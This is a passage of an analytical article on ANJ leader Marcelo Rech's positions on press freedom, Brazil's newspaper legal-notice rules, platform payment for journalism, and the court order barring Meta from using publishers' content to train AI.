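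Rech also distinguished criticism of the press from a siege. Criticism, which he called healthy and necessary, tries to improve and correct journalism. In a siege, a government uses official instruments to weaken or silence independent newspapers, and he named Turkey, Hungary and Russia as examples. The distinction is useful because it depends on a government's actions rather than its tone. It covers less of what happens to individual reporters, since much of the violence against them requires no official instruments. ABERT, the broadcasters' association, counted 72 cases of non-lethal violence in 2024, involving at least 84 journalists and news outlets, according to a summary by the ANJ.

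Rech gave the speech while Jair Bolsonaro was president of Brazil, and in it he accused Bolsonaro's government of starting down the road to a siege. Rech focused much more on the economics of news and on technology companies than on any Brazilian government in his 2022 interview with Yoshida and in his World News Day column two years later, when Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was in office.

The ANJ's committee on freedom of expression awards a press freedom prize each year. Martins told the Senate that it was Brazil's most important prize for the free practice of journalism. In March 2025 it went to Jayme Sirotsky, the 90-year-old president emeritus of RBS, who had led both the ANJ and the world newspaper association. The ANJ said the committee had chosen him unanimously for defending press freedoms.

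He was also a member of the family that had employed Rech for most of his working life. The committee chooses the winner, and there is no sign that Rech influenced it. Still, outsiders learn little about who has taken risks for press freedom when an association of newspaper owners honours one of its former presidents. The 2026 prize is easier to defend. Soares (2026) reported in November, in *Rosental Calmon Alves receberá o Prêmio ANJ de Liberdade de Imprensa 2026*, that it would go to Alves, a journalist and professor.

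### Legal notices

The official instrument Rech meant in his 2019 speech was Provisional Measure 892, which Bolsonaro had issued ten days earlier. A provisional measure is a presidential decree that takes effect at once with the force of law, but lapses after about four months unless Congress approves it.

Brazilian corporations had long been required to pay newspapers to publish their annual accounts. Measure 892 ended this requirement immediately. Companies could instead publish online, through the securities regulator and their own websites, at little or no cost.

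Rech called it retaliation, citing mainly Bolsonaro's joke that the measure repaid newspapers for their coverage of him. In April Congress had passed a law to move company accounts online gradually. From 2022, companies would print only a summary and put the full accounts on the newspaper's website. Bolsonaro had signed that law less than four months before he overrode it. Rech therefore described the measure as an affront to Congress as well as to the press.

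He asked why a president would use the power of his office to weaken newspapers and hasten the spread of "news deserts", places with no professional journalism. He pointed to Venezuela, which had a vibrant independent press two decades earlier and almost none by 2019. He said Brazil was very far from that and gave Congress much of the credit, adding that newspaper editorials had often praised its moderating role. This part of the speech was also lobbying, since Congress was about to decide whether the measure would stand.

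Whatever Bolsonaro's motive, there was a reasonable case for the measure. Printing accounts in newspapers is expensive, and investors who want them look online. Requiring companies to buy newspaper space amounts to a private tax, and most of their shareholders gain nothing from the printed page. If legal notices keep local journalism alive, they are a subsidy that Congress could pay openly out of the budget.

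Newspapers can answer that a company could bury or alter a document on its own website, while a newspaper gives creditors, employees and small shareholders a dated copy that the company doesn't control. This is a real advantage, but a public register could provide it too. The stronger objection to measure 892 is to how it was done. When a government can wipe out part of the newspapers' income in one day, and jokes that they deserved it, every editor has a reason to be careful, even if the abolished rule was a bad one.

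But the same objection applies to relying on legal notices. Whoever can change the law can take away that part of a newspaper's income, and the next government may be just as tempted to do so. Rech didn't discuss this in the Senate, or say how much money was at stake for the ANJ's members or for RBS, where he was still a vice-president. The loss would probably have been hardest on papers with few digital subscribers, because they have less other income to replace it.

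Congress never turned the measure into law, and it lapsed in December 2019. The gradual change that Bolsonaro had signed in April then went ahead, as Rech had asked. It is unclear how much the ANJ's campaign contributed, since Congress had its own reasons to defend a law it had just passed.

In March 2025 the ANJ announced a best-practice guide for companies' legal notices. A federal government website now hosts the guide. The association also publishes booklets on company accounts and on public tender notices. It presents these publications as a matter of transparency and security, and they are also a way to keep customers.

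### Payment for journalism

Rech told Yoshida in 2022 that the great challenge for journalism was to pay for itself, especially general-interest news. He said that many parts of the Brazilian interior had no professional journalist left even to report on the town hall, and that "digital gangsters" and amateurs filled the gap. He connected this with the debate about big technology companies, but did not yet say what they should do.

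In his 2024 column for World News Day, Rech argued that technology companies should pay journalism a "support fee" out of their profits. He compared them to the industries behind global warming, saying that their business produces "social pollution" as a side effect and that professional journalism cleans up much of it. World News Day is an annual campaign for journalism that the World Editors Forum runs with Canadian and South African partners. By the ANJ's count, more than 130 participants joined in Brazil in 2026.

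The analogy is loose because a pollution charge normally depends on how much a company emits, so the company can pay less by polluting less. Rech proposed no measure of social pollution, and a flat fee would give platforms no reason to change. Someone would also have to decide which outlets do the cleanup. If the state decides, it gains power over the newspapers it approves, which is close to what he feared in 2019.

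By August 2026 the ANJ listed copyright among its priorities, along with payment from digital platforms and AI companies, according to Tribuna Hoje. A platform would owe a support fee, which compensates society for harm, even if it used no news stories. A copyright payment is instead for the use of someone's work, so most of the money would go to the publishers with the largest archives, and a small paper in a news desert might get very little.

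The ANJ's main success so far came in court. New commercial terms from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, were due to take effect on 20 November 2026. They would have let Meta copy, store and analyse articles, photographs and videos from publishers' own websites, and publishers who refused would have lost their accounts. The ANJ sued with ABERT and the magazine publishers' association. On 3 November a São Paulo judge, Guilherme Madeira Dezem, suspended the terms in part and barred Meta from using the members' material without permission, including to train AI. The fine for disobeying is 1 million reais a day, up to 100 million, according to Gama (2026) in *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização*.

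Rech called the injunction historic and a first step towards stopping platforms and AI models from appropriating other people's content. The judge saw signs of copyright infringement and of abuse in the contract, but the order is precautionary and not final (Jornal Económico, *Justiça brasileira proíbe Meta de utilizar conteúdos da imprensa para treinar IA*, 2026). It doesn't make Meta pay anything, but it protects the publishers' power to refuse, which they need before they can negotiate a price.

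The ANJ's statement includes no reply from Meta. The company usually answers such demands by saying that publishers choose to post on its platforms and gain readers by doing so. In Canada, it has blocked news since 2023 rather than pay for it. AI developers such as OpenAI have argued in American courts that training on published material is fair use, a doctrine that Brazilian law lacks.

Congress would have to create a general right to payment. The Senate passed an AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024. The Senate's version would require developers to disclose which copyrighted works they used in training, let owners forbid that use, and make companies pay for works in commercial systems. Research bodies, libraries and some others would be exempt. Rech makes similar demands for permission and payment, but he does not name a price or say what share reporters should get in either his column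 or his statement on the injunction.

He has support in the government. Margareth Menezes, who became culture minister in 2023, and Marcos Alves de Souza, a copyright official at the ministry, argued for payment in *Direito autoral é insumo para a IA generativa e deve ser remunerado* (2026). The most influential objection in Brazil is about competition. At a hearing of Congress's Social Communication Council in August 2026, Sérgio Branco, who directs a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, called for openness about training data but warned against rules that would discourage companies from building models in Brazil, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). Foreign companies can train their models elsewhere, so a strict rule might mainly burden Brazilian developers unless it also applied to foreign systems sold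 in Brazil.

The AI bill has been stuck in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, made a vote conditional on agreement with the Senate, as Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* reported. In July Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections. Deputies were still discussing the bill on 1 October, along with 37 proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). By early December there was still no sign of a vote. The Chamber did pass a digital markets bill that week, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*, but that bill regulates competition and leaves payment for training data to the AI bill.
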